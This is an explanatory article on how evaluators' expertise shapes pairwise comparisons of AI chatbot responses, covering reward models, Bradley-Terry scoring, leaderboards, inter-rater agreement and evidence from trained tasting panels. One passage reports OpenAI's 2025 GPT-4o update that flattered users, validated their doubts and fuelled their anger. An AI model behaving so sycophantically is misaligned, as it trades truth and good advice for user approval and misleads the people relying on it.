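# How evaluator expertise affects comparisons of AI behaviour

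## What it means to judge one AI response better than another

Developers of AI chatbots often study how a system behaves by showing an evaluator two responses to the same request and asking which is better. This is called a pairwise comparison, and the evaluator can be a person or another AI model. Some evaluators are experts, with long training or practice in the subject of the request, while others are non-experts, such as crowd workers (who do small paid tasks online) or ordinary users. How much expertise changes the choice, and whether the change matters, depends a good deal on the purpose of the comparison.

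In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on that training method, Lambert (2026) gives two responses to someone who asks how to sleep better. The first is a single plain sentence that suggests keeping a regular bedtime, avoiding caffeine late in the day, and making the bedroom quiet and dark. The second uses headings and lists. It gives similar advice and adds morning light, a fixed wake time, something to do when lying awake, and a suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble lasts.

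Many people would probably pick the longer response. A sleep doctor might pick it too, but for its advice to get out of bed when wide awake, which is sound and missing from the short response. Another doctor might prefer the short one, thinking that a tired person will follow three instructions but not nine. The developer usually sees only which response was chosen, not the reasoning.

### Where the choices go

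Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which predicts which response evaluators would choose. They add a small layer to a language model so that it gives a prompt and response a single number, the score. They then train it on pairs of responses that evaluators have already compared, until the chosen response tends to get the higher score. After that, the chatbot writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. The evaluators' choices therefore shape answers to requests that no evaluator saw.

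The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(evaluator chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, for example, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1) ≈ 0.73, so evaluators should choose A about 73 times in 100. During training, the reward model's penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the evaluator's actual choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the evaluator chose A and 1.31 if they chose B.

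The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A high score therefore means that a response tends to be preferred to the alternatives, not that it is good. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often incorrect, because both responses may be wrong and the evaluator has picked the less bad one. The formula also has no term for the evaluator, so a pharmacist's choice counts the same as a passer-by's unless the developer uses an extended model that lets evaluators differ. Training often ignores the strength of a preference too, because some developers collect choices on a five-point or eight-point scale and then reduce them to a win or loss.

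Leaderboards use the same arithmetic to rank whole models. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe a public website where a user types any request, reads responses from two anonymous models, and votes for one, declares a tie or marks both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. They chose comparison over scoring each response separately because they saw no easy way to hold a large and changing crowd to one grading standard. The site, now called Arena, had about 240,000 votes in January 2024. By 18 November 2026, it had 9,191,536 votes on 422 models, with the first-placed model at 1,526 points and the tenth at 1,498 (Arena, 2026).

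Those points are rescaled Bradley-Terry scores. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent explain in *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) that, by the usual convention, a 400-point gap gives the higher-scoring model 10-to-1 odds of winning. If Arena's scale follows this convention, the 28 points between first and tenth place give odds of 10^(28/400), or about 1.17 to 1. The top model would then win roughly 54% of its decisive votes against the tenth.

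Comparisons can also determine whether a company releases a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that the company tested on a small number of users. Such trials draw on side-by-side preferences, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and usage. The users seemed to like the update, but some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and completed the rollout on 25 April 2025. Three days later it started to withdraw the update because the new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger.

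### What users like, and which response is better

The GPT-4o episode is fairly good evidence that users can prefer worse responses. It is weaker evidence that the experts judged better, because none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of truth or good advice, and some were more concerned about tone and style. But it does show that two purposes of a comparison, predicting what users will like and finding out which response is better, can lead to different answers.

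Non-experts are the right evaluators if the purpose is to predict which response people will like, because the developer wants to know their taste. Sleep doctors would be poor judges of which sleep advice the public enjoys reading. Food companies similarly ask consumers which product they like and trained tasters how the products differ. If the purpose is instead to find the better response, evaluators have to be able to see what makes it better, and whether they like a response is at most a clue to its quality.

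Zilinskas and colleagues analysed 137,293 decisive votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs, and found that responses with more bold text won more often. One standard deviation more bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning after controlling for which model wrote the response and for its other formatting, and with 11% higher odds after also controlling for length and language. An 11% rise in the odds lifts an even chance of winning a single vote to only about 53%, but across the whole leaderboard, adjusting for formatting alone moved one Mistral model from third place to twenty-fourth.

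Zilinskas and colleagues caution that stronger models may also lay out their answers more clearly, in which case adjusting for formatting removes a real sign of quality. They compared the rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of how capable models are. Over 38 models, the raw ranking correlated with the index at 0.72 and the formatting-adjusted ranking at 0.70, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Users' votes therefore carry information about capability but fall short of measuring it. Finding out how much of the bold-text effect comes from appearance alone would take an experiment that varies the layout and holds the content fixed.

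### Extension, evidence and authority

Calling one response "better" doesn't settle whose standard applies. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, addresses this by asking why a developer should take an evaluator's choice into account. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and annotation is the field's word for this kind of judging.) Coyne finds three possible reasons, and expertise plays a different role in each.

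Under extension, evaluators stand in for the system's designers, who lack the time to judge every case themselves. Evaluators should choose as the designers would, and the designers may overrule any choice they dislike. Expertise here means understanding what the designers want, so a crowd worker who has studied the instructions could outperform a professor who has not. The team behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early chatbot-like model, took this approach. According to Coyne, it used 75% agreement with the researchers as a soft cut-off when selecting evaluators. OpenAI's testers in the GPT-4o case also had this kind of expertise, since they were model designers who knew the company's rules for model behaviour well.

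When evaluators serve as a source of evidence, they tell developers something the developers don't already know. If the question is factual, such as whether a response gives the right dose of a medicine, subject expertise matters most, and Coyne allows that developers may exclude people who lack it. If the question is what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a phrase offensive, developers need either a representative sample, whose members need no special qualification, or people who are unusually good at judging what the community thinks.

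When evaluators are treated as having authority, their choice counts because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a small legislature, a random and representative group whose decision gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer disagrees with it. For example, they might decide whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but whether to decline is a question of democratic legitimacy. Expertise doesn't entitle anyone to a larger vote here, and choosing evaluators for their expertise would undermine the group's only claim to authority.

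A bare request to pick the better response can call for any of these. In the sleep example, whether the caffeine advice is right is a matter of evidence, and a doctor should judge it. Whether the chatbot should use so many headings is mostly a matter of extension, and the company can decide it. An evaluator who must give one answer will combine the two, with weights that others cannot see. Coyne suspects that such unclear instructions partly explain why evaluators so often disagree, and recommends that developers split the judgment into separate qualities and choose evaluators for each. The argument is conceptual, and Coyne notes that researchers have yet to test how far the wording of instructions changes what evaluators do. Still, it is a reason to specify what experts are judging before asking whether they are better evaluators.

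### Measuring the quality of judgments

The simplest measure of agreement is a percentage: the share of items on which two evaluators give the same judgment. It flatters them, because two people who chose at random between left and right would agree on half of all pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the agreement they actually reach and p_e is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each evaluator uses each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

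The correction for chance agreement can be large. Suppose two evaluators agree on 88 items out of 100. If the items are pairs, and each evaluator picks the left-hand response half the time, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76. Suppose instead that the items are single responses and each evaluator marks 10 of the 100 as harmful. Chance would then produce 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% agreement, and kappa falls to 0.06 / 0.18 = 0.33. The evaluators agree on only four harmful responses, and their other 84 agreements are on easy cases that neither marked as harmful. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the correction to more than two evaluators.

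For numerical scores the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items:

ICC = V_items / (V_items + V_evaluators + V_error)

V_items is the variance between items, V_evaluators is the variance between generous and severe evaluators, and V_error is the remaining variance. If one evaluator scores four responses 2, 4, 6 and 8, and another scores them 4, 6, 8 and 10, the formula gives 0.77 because the second evaluator is always two points more generous. A second version of the measure leaves out V_evaluators and gives 1. Studies report both versions, so readers need to know which one a figure refers to. In a pairwise comparison, the two evaluators would pick the same winner every time, which is a large part of the appeal of comparing responses instead of grading them.

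All of these measure reliability, which is how consistently evaluators judge. Validity is whether the judgments capture what they are supposed to capture. The direct test of validity is accuracy against a reference standard, meaning the share of judgments that match an answer the researcher has independent reason to trust, such as a biopsy result or a deliberately planted error. Often the best available reference is a consensus of experts. Using one is reasonable, but it assumes that the experts are right and so cannot test whether they are.

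Reliability limits accuracy. When two evaluators choose different winners and only one response is better, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 40% of pairs, their average accuracy cannot exceed 80%. But evaluators who agree on every pair can have any level of accuracy. Low agreement is also not always a fault. Coyne points out that when evaluators represent a population's tastes, or exercise authority on its behalf, disagreement may simply reflect differences between people.

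Evaluators can agree with one another completely and still be wrong more often than right. Suppose three non-experts compare ten pairs of responses about medicine doses, where one response in each pair states the right dose and the other a dangerous one. None of them knows the doses, so they all judge by clarity and layout, and in six pairs they choose the dangerous response because it is clearer. They agree on every pair, so their percentage agreement is 100% and their kappa is 1, but their accuracy is 40%. A pharmacist judges the same pairs and gets all ten right, and so agrees with each of the others on only four. If everyone picks left and right equally often, the pharmacist's kappa with each of them is −0.2. A developer who screened evaluators by how well they agreed with the group would keep the three non-experts and drop the pharmacist.

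## Three ways expertise changes a comparison

The three non-experts in the dosing example chose badly because they could not tell which dose was right. Other non-experts might know the right dose and still pick the clearer response, because clarity matters more to them. Others might care most about the right dose but often misread the numbers. A developer who sees only the choices would see much the same disagreement with the pharmacist in each case. The remedies differ, so a model that separates the causes is useful.

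In the model used here, evaluators can differ in their sensitivity (how reliably they notice that one response is better in some respect), their criterion weights (how much each quality counts for them), and their cut point (how good a single response must be for them to call it acceptable).

### The formula

To let evaluators differ, the Bradley-Terry formula needs a sensitivity β_j and a set of weights w_j for each evaluator j:

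P(j chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β_j × d_j))

d_j = w_j,accuracy × (accuracy of A − accuracy of B) + w_j,fluency × (fluency of A − fluency of B) + …

The sum d_j is how much better A is than B by evaluator j's own weights, which add up to 1. An evaluator with a β of 0 is equally likely to pick either response. One with a very high β almost always picks the response that scores higher by their own weights, whether or not those weights are sensible.

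The parts of this model appear in earlier work. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give the version with a separate β for each evaluator and write a response's score as a weighted sum of its features. The closest precedent for the whole model is a paper on image labelling, *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds* (Welinder, Branson and colleagues, 2010). It assumes that each worker gets a noisy impression of a photograph's features, weights them in their own way, and answers yes if the total passes their own threshold. Less noise in that model corresponds to a higher β in this one.

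### Why the cut point drops out

Grading needs the cut point. Andrich (1978), in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*, points out that someone who responds to a single item is in effect comparing it with a position of their own. The same formula therefore works for grading, with the cut point c_j in place of the second response:

P(j accepts A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β_j × (q_jA − c_j)))

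Here q_jA is the total quality of A by j's weights. When j compares two responses, the same cut point applies to both, and it disappears in the subtraction:

(q_jA − c_j) − (q_jB − c_j) = q_jA − q_jB = d_j

Suppose response A scores 4 for accuracy and 3 for fluency, and response B scores the reverse. Two evaluators both weight accuracy 0.8 and fluency 0.2, so A is worth 3.8 and B is worth 3.2. Both have a β of 2. The lenient evaluator, with a cut point of 3, accepts A 83% of the time and B 60% of the time. The strict one, with a cut point of 4, accepts A 40% of the time and B 17% of the time. When asked which response is better, each picks A 77% of the time, even though their grades make them appear to disagree about the responses.

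British exam boards adopted paired comparison largely for this reason, as Bramley (2007) recounts in *Paired Comparison Methods*. They wanted to know whether grades from different boards represented the same standard. Under the earlier method, senior examiners judged whether each exam script was above, at or below their own board's standard, which worked only if the examiners had the same standard in mind. Asking them which of two scripts was better removed that requirement without any statistical correction.

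The cancellation works only if evaluators hold both items to the same standard and have to choose between them. A judge who is harsher on a rival board's scripts still distorts the result. Bramley notes that allowing ties would bring back part of the problem, since judges differ in how wide a range they count as equal, and that some studies told judges to toss a coin if they could not separate two scripts. Arena's option to mark both responses as bad probably has a similar effect, because a strict user will choose it for pairs where a lenient user would pick a winner.

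The subtraction does not remove differences in weights. Bramley's examiners could be as severe or generous as they liked, but the exercise was valid only if they broadly agreed on what makes one script better than another.

### Three evaluators compared

If A is one unit more accurate and B is one unit more fluent, an expert who weights accuracy 0.8 and fluency 0.2 has a d of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Multiplying d by the expert's β of 2 gives 1.2, which the formula converts to a 77% chance of choosing A.

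One non-expert has the same weights as the expert but a β of 0.5. This unreliable non-expert often fails to see which response is better by those weights, and so picks A only 57% of the time. Another non-expert is as sensitive as the expert, with a β of 2, but weights accuracy 0.4 and fluency 0.6. For this fluency-minded non-expert, d is −0.2 and A wins 40% of the time. The table adds three other kinds of pair, each with differences of one unit.

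| How often each evaluator picks A | A more accurate, B more fluent | A more accurate, fluency equal | A more fluent, accuracy equal | A better on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert (β 2, weights 0.8 and 0.2) | 77% | 83% | 60% | 88% |
| Unreliable non-expert (β 0.5, weights 0.8 and 0.2) | 57% | 60% | 52% | 62% |
| Fluency-minded non-expert (β 2, weights 0.4 and 0.6) | 40% | 69% | 77% | 88% |

The unreliable non-expert leans the same way as the expert on every pair, but less strongly. The fluency-minded non-expert reverses the expert's preference on the first pair and matches it exactly on the last. The effect of unusual weights therefore depends on the responses being compared. If the more accurate response is usually also the more fluent one, the fluency-minded non-expert will do about as well as the expert. They will do worse when a developer asks them to compare a clumsy correct answer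 with a polished wrong one.

### What each error looks like in data

Evaluators often disagree. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) reports that the teams behind InstructGPT and two similar projects found that evaluators and researchers disagreed on 23% to 37% of comparisons, though these rates don't show why.

On the first pair in the table, the expert and the unreliable non-expert will make the same choice 54% of the time. Now imagine someone with a β of 2 who weights accuracy 0.575 and fluency 0.425. This person also picks A 57% of the time, and so also agrees with the expert 54% of the time. One of the two is mostly guessing and the other has a steady view that differs from the expert's, but on this pair their choices are statistically identical. (Even two experts with the same weights and a β of 2 would agree on it only 64% of the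 time.)

Other pairs can distinguish the unreliable non-expert from the fluency-minded one. When A is better on both accuracy and fluency, the unreliable non-expert picks it 62% of the time and the fluency-minded one 88%. Showing this pair twice also helps. If evaluators don't remember their first answer, the unreliable non-expert repeats it 53% of the time and the fluency-minded one 79%. On the pair that sets accuracy against fluency, the rates are 51% and 52%, so a developer who repeated only hard trade-offs would learn almost nothing about which kind of evaluator they have.

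Exam researchers look for unusual judges by fitting one common scale to everyone's choices and then checking whose choices the scale predicts badly. Bramley interprets a large misfit as a sign that the judge has a different idea of quality, but an unreliable judge could also produce one. If the evaluator favours fluency, the badly predicted choices should be concentrated in pairs where the more fluent response is less accurate. If the evaluator is unreliable, they should be spread across all kinds of pairs. An unusual cut point is visible only in grading, where a strict evaluator rejects more responses of every kind but still ranks them in the usual order.

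Welinder and colleagues recovered patterns of this kind from bare yes-or-no labels. In one experiment, crowd workers sorted 200 pictures of "greebles", which are computer-generated creatures, into two classes. The researchers had told some workers that the classes differed in height and others that they differed in colour. Without access to those instructions, the method found two groups of workers that matched them. In another experiment, 40 workers said whether each of 240 photographs showed a duck. Some separated ducks from everything else, some counted grebes as ducks, and some counted grebes and geese. The last two groups seem to have applied a broader idea of a duck fairly consistently, and would often have agreed with one another, so they were not necessarily careless. This is good evidence that differences in weights exist among real evaluators and that data can reveal them, although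 few developers collect as many as 40 judgments per item.

Some workers in the greeble experiment also misread an ambiguous instruction and gave their answers the wrong way round. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a model that accounts for this by allowing β to be negative. An evaluator with the expert's weights and a β of −2 would pick A 23% of the time on the first pair. A developer who noticed this could reverse the evaluator's choices and use them.

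This diagnosis is easy to get wrong. Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate β from repeated choices on a single pair by taking the natural logarithm of the odds. This gives ln(0.77 / 0.23) ≈ 1.2 for the expert and about 0.3 for the unreliable non-expert. The four-to-one ratio is correct, and finding it doesn't require knowing how much better A was. But the method gives −0.4 for the non-expert who favours fluency, as it might for someone who had the instructions backwards. Freedman and colleagues assume that evaluators share one idea of what is better, and explicitly set aside differences in values. If a developer reversed this non-expert's choices, the reversed choices would be wrong 88% of the time on pairs where one response is better on both qualities.

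Pooling choices from different evaluators hides even more. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on calibrating reward models to individual evaluators, notes that standard training ignores who made each choice and so fits an average evaluator who matches nobody. An equal mix of choices from the expert and the fluency-minded non-expert favours A 58% of the time on the first pair, almost the same rate as for the unreliable non-expert alone, though both evaluators in the mix are highly sensitive. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that identifying the mix of preferences among varied evaluators requires rankings of three or more responses, not just pairwise choices. Rankings help because they tie several choices to the same person. Distinguishing unreliability from different weights also matters when many evaluators vote, because random errors tend to cancel but shared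 weights do not.

Psychologists who study numerical judgments split accuracy up in a similar way. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) give the approximation

r_a ≈ G × R_e × R_s

where r_a is the correlation between a person's judgments and the truth, R_e is how predictable the truth is from the available clues, R_s is how consistently the person uses those clues, and G is how well the person's use of them matches the way they actually relate to the truth. With R_e at 0.9, someone with a G of 0.9 and an R_s of 0.6 reaches an accuracy of 0.49, and so does someone with those two numbers swapped. Doherty and colleagues add that G is typically high. If that held for AI responses, inconsistency would be a more common problem than bad weights. It may not hold, because a chatbot can be fluent and wrong at the same time, which is just the case where weights matter most.

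### Where the model is too simple

The least realistic assumption is that each person has a single β. A pharmacist may easily spot errors about medicines but miss most errors about tax law. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) let β depend on the pair as well as the evaluator. They trained simulated agents on choices from four artificial evaluators with different specialities. On a task where the agent learns to walk, the average final score was 259 when the evaluator for each pair was chosen at random and 890 when it was always the most expert one. The gain is an optimistic estimate because the program was given each evaluator's β, which no developer knows. Their setup also includes pairs outside everyone's expertise. Two answers about whether a hospital may legally give an unapproved drug might be such a pair if no evaluator knows both the law and the drug.

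β also absorbs whatever the model leaves out. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, explain that people who choose by some factor the researcher has not included look more random than they are. An evaluator who consistently prefers the friendlier response would seem unreliable in a model that contains only accuracy and fluency. Hess and Train also show that choice data cannot separate overall sensitivity from other reasons why a person's weights might all be large or small together. Choices reveal only β multiplied by each weight, which for the expert is 1.6 for accuracy and 0.4 for fluency. Someone who cares just as much about accuracy and four times as much about fluency has 1.6 for both. Once the weights have to add up to 1, this person gets a β of 3.2 and seems more sensitive than the expert, without necessarily noticing anything the expert misses.

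The formula also doesn't determine whose weights are right. The expert's 0.8 and 0.2 are a natural standard for a question about a medicine dose. But someone who puts more weight on fluency in a wedding speech may just have different taste. Liu, Shi and Sun regard choosing the target (an average preference, a group's or an individual's) as the central difficulty, ahead of fitting a richer model. In Coyne's terms, a difference in weights is an error only when the evaluator's role is to provide evidence about something the expert knows better.

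Finally, an evaluator may never notice a certain fault, which has the same effect in the formula as a weight of zero. If a non-expert has the expert's weights and the expert's β of 2 but cannot see that A is more accurate, the accuracy term is zero, d is −0.2, and A wins 40% of the time. A wins equally often with the fluency-minded non-expert, who saw the difference in accuracy but cared less about it.

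Researchers who study consumer choice have run into a related confusion. Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, discuss studies that estimated how many people ignore an attribute such as price, including one estimate of 90%. When they analysed three datasets with a model that also let the weight given to an attribute vary from person to person, the estimated share who ignored it fell substantially, in some cases to zero. Many of the people the simpler model classed as ignoring an attribute may just have given it little weight.

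A developer can tell the two kinds of non-expert apart by pointing out the inaccuracy in B and asking again. The non-expert who had missed it should now pick A 77% of the time, like the expert, while the one who values fluency should still pick A 40% of the time.

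## What trained tasting panels show about learning to tell things apart

Practice is the obvious remedy for an evaluator who misses real differences. Food and drink companies have relied on practised tasters since the early twentieth century, and many now keep small trained panels to test whether two products differ and how. Experiments on these panels are useful here because the experimenter decides what goes into each sample and so knows which answers are right.

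### Making a panel

According to *Practice guide for sensory panel training Part 2* (Hanrieder, Sippel and colleagues, 2018), a panel's leader usually decides first what the assessors (the field's name for its evaluators) will need to detect, then screens volunteers, trains those who pass and gives them a final test. Screening checks how well people perceive basic tastes, smells and textures and whether they can tell similar products apart. *Trained vs. consumer panels for analytical testing* (Ares and Varela) cites an estimate that about 30% of volunteers fail.

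Training then gives the panel a shared vocabulary, with reference samples to fix what each word means. A beer panel's trainer might add isoamyl acetate, which smells of banana, to a beer so everyone uses "banana" for the same smell. The assessors also practise rating the strength of each quality on a scale that has its own reference samples. They taste from identical containers labelled with random three-digit codes, sometimes under coloured light that hides the product's appearance. Hanrieder and colleagues recommend rechecking assessors at least once a year, because age, illness and medication alter the senses and people forget methods they don't use.

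The panel leader checks whether each assessor can tell the products apart, gives the same sample similar scores on different occasions, and agrees with the other assessors. An assessor who fails these checks may need more training or have to leave the panel.

Many panels fall short of this. *Review on characteristics of trained sensory panels in food science* (Djekic, Lorenzo and colleagues, 2021) examined 179 trained panels in recent papers from 16 journals. About two-thirds had between eight and twelve members. More than 80% of the papers didn't report how long training lasted. Those that did typically described up to ten sessions of about an hour and a half, whereas recommendations range from 10 hours to over 100. Only about 12% reported checking that the training had worked. The review left out the field's two specialist journals, where reporting is better, so reporting across the whole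 field is probably better than these figures suggest. Still, "trained" can mean anything from an afternoon of training to several years, which makes studies of training hard to compare.

### Tests with a right answer

In the paired-comparison test, an assessor gets two coded samples and says which has more of a named quality, such as saltiness. An assessor who guesses has a one in two chance of being right (American Society of Brewing Chemists [ASBC], 2015). This is a pairwise comparison like those in AI training, except that it asks about a single quality and the experimenter knows the answer.

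In a triangle test, the assessor gets three samples, two of them identical, and picks the odd one out without being told which quality to look for. The chance of guessing correctly is one in three. In ASBC's *Triangle Test Scenario*, a brewer wants to boil a pilsner for 80 minutes instead of 90 and uses the test to find out whether anyone can taste the change. Guidance from the FAO, the United Nations food agency, includes an example with 12 assessors, who receive the samples in six different orders so that position doesn't reveal the answer. Eight of them answer correctly, which is enough to conclude that the products differ. If all 12 were guessing, four would be right on average, and eight or more would be right less than 2% of the time.

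A simple correction for guessing assumes that a share p of tasters detect the difference and everyone else guesses:

share correct = p + (1 − p) / 3

If 55% of answers are correct, p is about 0.33, so roughly a third of the tasters noticed a difference. If 40% are correct, p is 0.1.

Tasters' scores also depend on the form of the question. Sensory scientists measure the size of a difference as d′, the gap between two products' average impressions divided by the spread in a taster's impressions of the same product. According to ASBC (2022), consumers recognise two samples as different once d′ exceeds 1.66. Under the standard model, a taster who knows which quality to look for will be right about 88% of the time when comparing two samples that differ by that much. In a triangle test, the same taster will be right only about 54% of the time, partly because there are three noisy impressions to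 compare instead of two. A taster who scores poorly on a triangle test may therefore still be fairly good at judging a named quality.

### Who should describe and who should say what they like

The traditional rule in sensory science is that trained assessors measure differences and consumers report liking. This is partly because training teaches assessors to set their own preferences aside, and because a panel of about ten people cannot represent a market. Hanrieder and colleagues say that liking tests are "never conducted with trained personnel", but 15% of the papers in Djekic and colleagues' review used them with trained panels. In the earlier formula, criterion weights affect answers about liking but not answers about one quality at a time.

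The other half of the rule, that consumers cannot describe products reliably, is more controversial. In *Experts Versus Consumers*, Moskowitz (1996) had experts and consumers rate 37 sauces on the same qualities. The two groups' ratings correlated highly, and Moskowitz concluded that consumers can validly rate what they taste. Dugle (1997), Hough (1998) and others strongly criticised the paper. A high correlation across 37 products leaves room for doubt, because it can easily arise if many of the products are very different, and because it concerns group averages, not individuals.

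Ares and Varela review the usual arguments that trained panels are more acute, more reliable and cheaper. They find many studies in which training improved discrimination and many in which it didn't. They consider the usual reliability comparison with consumers unfair, because trained assessors have had the terms and scales explained to them and consumers usually haven't. A permanent panel is economical for a company that runs daily tests, but not for one with a few projects a year.

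Some of the best evidence that consumers can match trained panels comes from a perfume study. *How reliable are the consumers?* (Worch, Lê and Punter, 2008) compared 103 untrained Dutch consumers with a trained panel of 12 from a French beauty school, who rated the same twelve perfumes. Each group's average ratings were turned into a map in which similar perfumes lie close together. The two maps were nearly the same, with a similarity coefficient of 0.93, even though the groups used different lists of qualities. The consumers also told the perfumes apart on citrus, which the panel narrowly failed to do.

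Each perfume's position was about equally uncertain for the two groups. Since there were 103 consumers and only 12 panel members, each consumer's ratings must have been roughly three times as scattered as a panel member's. Training therefore made individuals more precise, but the larger number of consumers made up for the difference. The panel wasn't highly trained. Its members, 11 students and a teacher, had agreed on a vocabulary and practised its most difficult terms, but three of them could separate the perfumes on fewer than half of the qualities. A more experienced panel might have been harder to match.

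Ares and Varela describe a similar pattern in an earlier study of vanilla milk desserts by Ares, Bruzzone and Giménez. Most consumers could not use the rating scales to show differences in texture, and ratings of complex qualities such as creaminess varied widely from person to person. Yet the consumers' average ratings separated the desserts as a trained panel's did. Ares and Varela think that consumers can usually replace trained assessors for tasks like this one, if the method suits untrained people. For example, they recommend asking consumers to sort products into groups or tick the words that apply, because neither task requires a common scale.

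They make an exception for subtle differences and for quality control. Consumers may miss a defect, or notice it and like it. In Delgado and Guinard's olive oil study, most consumers' liking did not match the experts' quality ratings. Fusty, musty and rancid flavours, which experts count as defects, made people like the oil more, so averaging more consumers' ratings would only have confirmed that preference.

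Training can also direct attention away from what consumers notice. Ares and Varela give the example of two espressos that differ only in their foam. Consumers may find one too bitter because the foam changes how the coffee feels in the mouth. Trained assessors rate the two as equally bitter because they have learned to judge each quality separately. The panel might not taste the foam at all, since some laboratories pour coffee into thermos flasks to keep the samples uniform.

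### What practice improves

In a direct test, experience gave a modest advantage at most. Sauvageot, Herbreteau and colleagues (2012), in *A comparison between nine laboratories performing triangle tests*, gave two pairs of soft drinks to eight groups of 60 consumers and seven smaller groups with some or much practice at the test. They chose the dilutions so that about 55% of answers would be correct for one pair and 40% for the other. On the easier pair, the results of one consumer group and one trained group fell far short of showing a difference. On the harder pair, the results indicated that the drinks were similar in every consumer group, but not in three of the practised groups.

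Sauvageot and colleagues attribute the second result to the practised groups' slightly better performance. Group size may also have contributed. Each consumer group gave 180 answers per pair, while each practised group gave only 54, and having fewer answers makes it harder to establish that two drinks are similar.

In *The influence of training and expertise on the multisensory perception of beer*, Van Doorn, Watson and colleagues reviewed 12 studies and found some improvement in seven. In one, by Clapperton and Piggott in 1979, people with more knowledge and experience of beer were better at telling four beers apart. But the groups also received different instructions, and some drank from clear glasses and others from black tumblers, so the advantage may not be due to experience alone.

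In a more careful study, Chollet and Valentin (2001) trained 22 people for an hour a week over 11 weeks and compared them with 18 untrained people. Both groups tasted six commercial beers and six beers with an added flavour. They sorted the beers similarly and matched the commercial beers to written descriptions equally well, but the trained group was better at matching the beers with added flavours. When a beer had an added lilac or metallic flavour, trained tasters recognised a fault and called the beer unpleasant, while untrained tasters missed the flavour and described the beer as light or insipid.

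Chollet, Valentin and Abdi (2005) ran a longer experiment to test how far such gains extend to new products. They trained 19 people for an hour a week over two years to describe beer and detect off-flavours such as butter, cabbage and cardboard. Afterwards, the trained assessors were better than 20 novices at telling beers apart by smell if they knew the beers from training, but had no significant advantage with unfamiliar ones. They were also better at matching beers to descriptions, and this advantage held for new beers as well as familiar ones.

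Ares and Varela report the researchers' explanation that people learn whichever features best separate the products they practise on, and that these features may be useless for other products. The sensitivity β therefore depends on the combination of evaluator and material, much as it did for Daniels-Koch and Freedman's artificial evaluators with different specialities.

With groups of about 20, the experiment could easily have missed a small advantage on unfamiliar beers, but later studies found the same limit. In one, *Becoming a beer expert* (2015), Lelièvre-Desmas, Chollet and colleagues gave 19 drinkers repeated tastings with feedback during a 70-hour brewing course. The drinkers learned whether the beers they had tasted were top-fermented or bottom-fermented, but could not classify new ones. Much of this evidence comes from overlapping teams that include Chollet and Valentin, so replication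 by other researchers would be valuable. The limit may also be less strict for wine, where Van Doorn and colleagues find more consistent benefits from training.

Researchers agree less about how quickly people improve. Ares and Varela cite studies by Byrne and colleagues in which discrimination and agreement improved most in the first few sessions. Chollet and Valentin (2006) found no improvement in discrimination after 15 hours of training, although people agreed more about which beers belonged together. This may be because some early gains come from learning the procedure. In a sorting experiment by Patris and colleagues, trained assessors worked faster and smelled the beers more often than novices did, and the researchers pointed out that novices could be told to do the same. Peron and Allen (1988) found a benefit from five minutes of tasting practice, though with only ten people per group.

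Training also doesn't stop people from relying on whatever is most conspicuous. Lelièvre and colleagues (2009) asked 17 assessors with an average of 3.5 years of training and 21 untrained people to sort blonde, amber and dark beers from three breweries. Under red light, which hid the colours, both groups sorted the beers by brewery. When they could see the colours, both groups sorted by colour, yet the trained assessors said they had gone by taste and smell.

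### Trained assessors and wine experts

A credential in a subject is different from training as an assessor. A research summary from UC Davis describes a wine expert as someone with extensive experience of wine who can judge the effects of grapes, production and ageing, and an expert assessor as someone with acute senses who judges consistently. Wine experts usually work alone or in small groups and don't go through a panel's screening and calibration. Ares and Varela cite a comparison by Zamora and Guirao in which members of a trained panel agreed with each other more closely than wine experts did, while the experts were better at telling the wines' qualities apart.

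*An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) tested how consistently expert judges scored the same wine. Each year from 2005 to 2008, 65 to 70 judges took part in panels of four, and each panel received 30 wines that included three samples from the same bottle. Only about 10% of judges gave all three samples scores in the same medal group, and another 10% sometimes scored the same wine anywhere from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked.

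Unusual criterion weights cannot explain these results, because each judge was scoring the same wine more than once. Either the judges' impressions varied from one sample to the next or their cut points moved as they went through the 30 wines. The medal groups also make small changes look large, since a one-point difference can turn a silver into a gold. Asking judges to compare wines side by side would reduce the effect of moving cut points, but not the effect of variation in their impressions. Hodgson did not test non-experts in the same way, so the study shows that expert judges are unreliable, but not that anyone else would do better.

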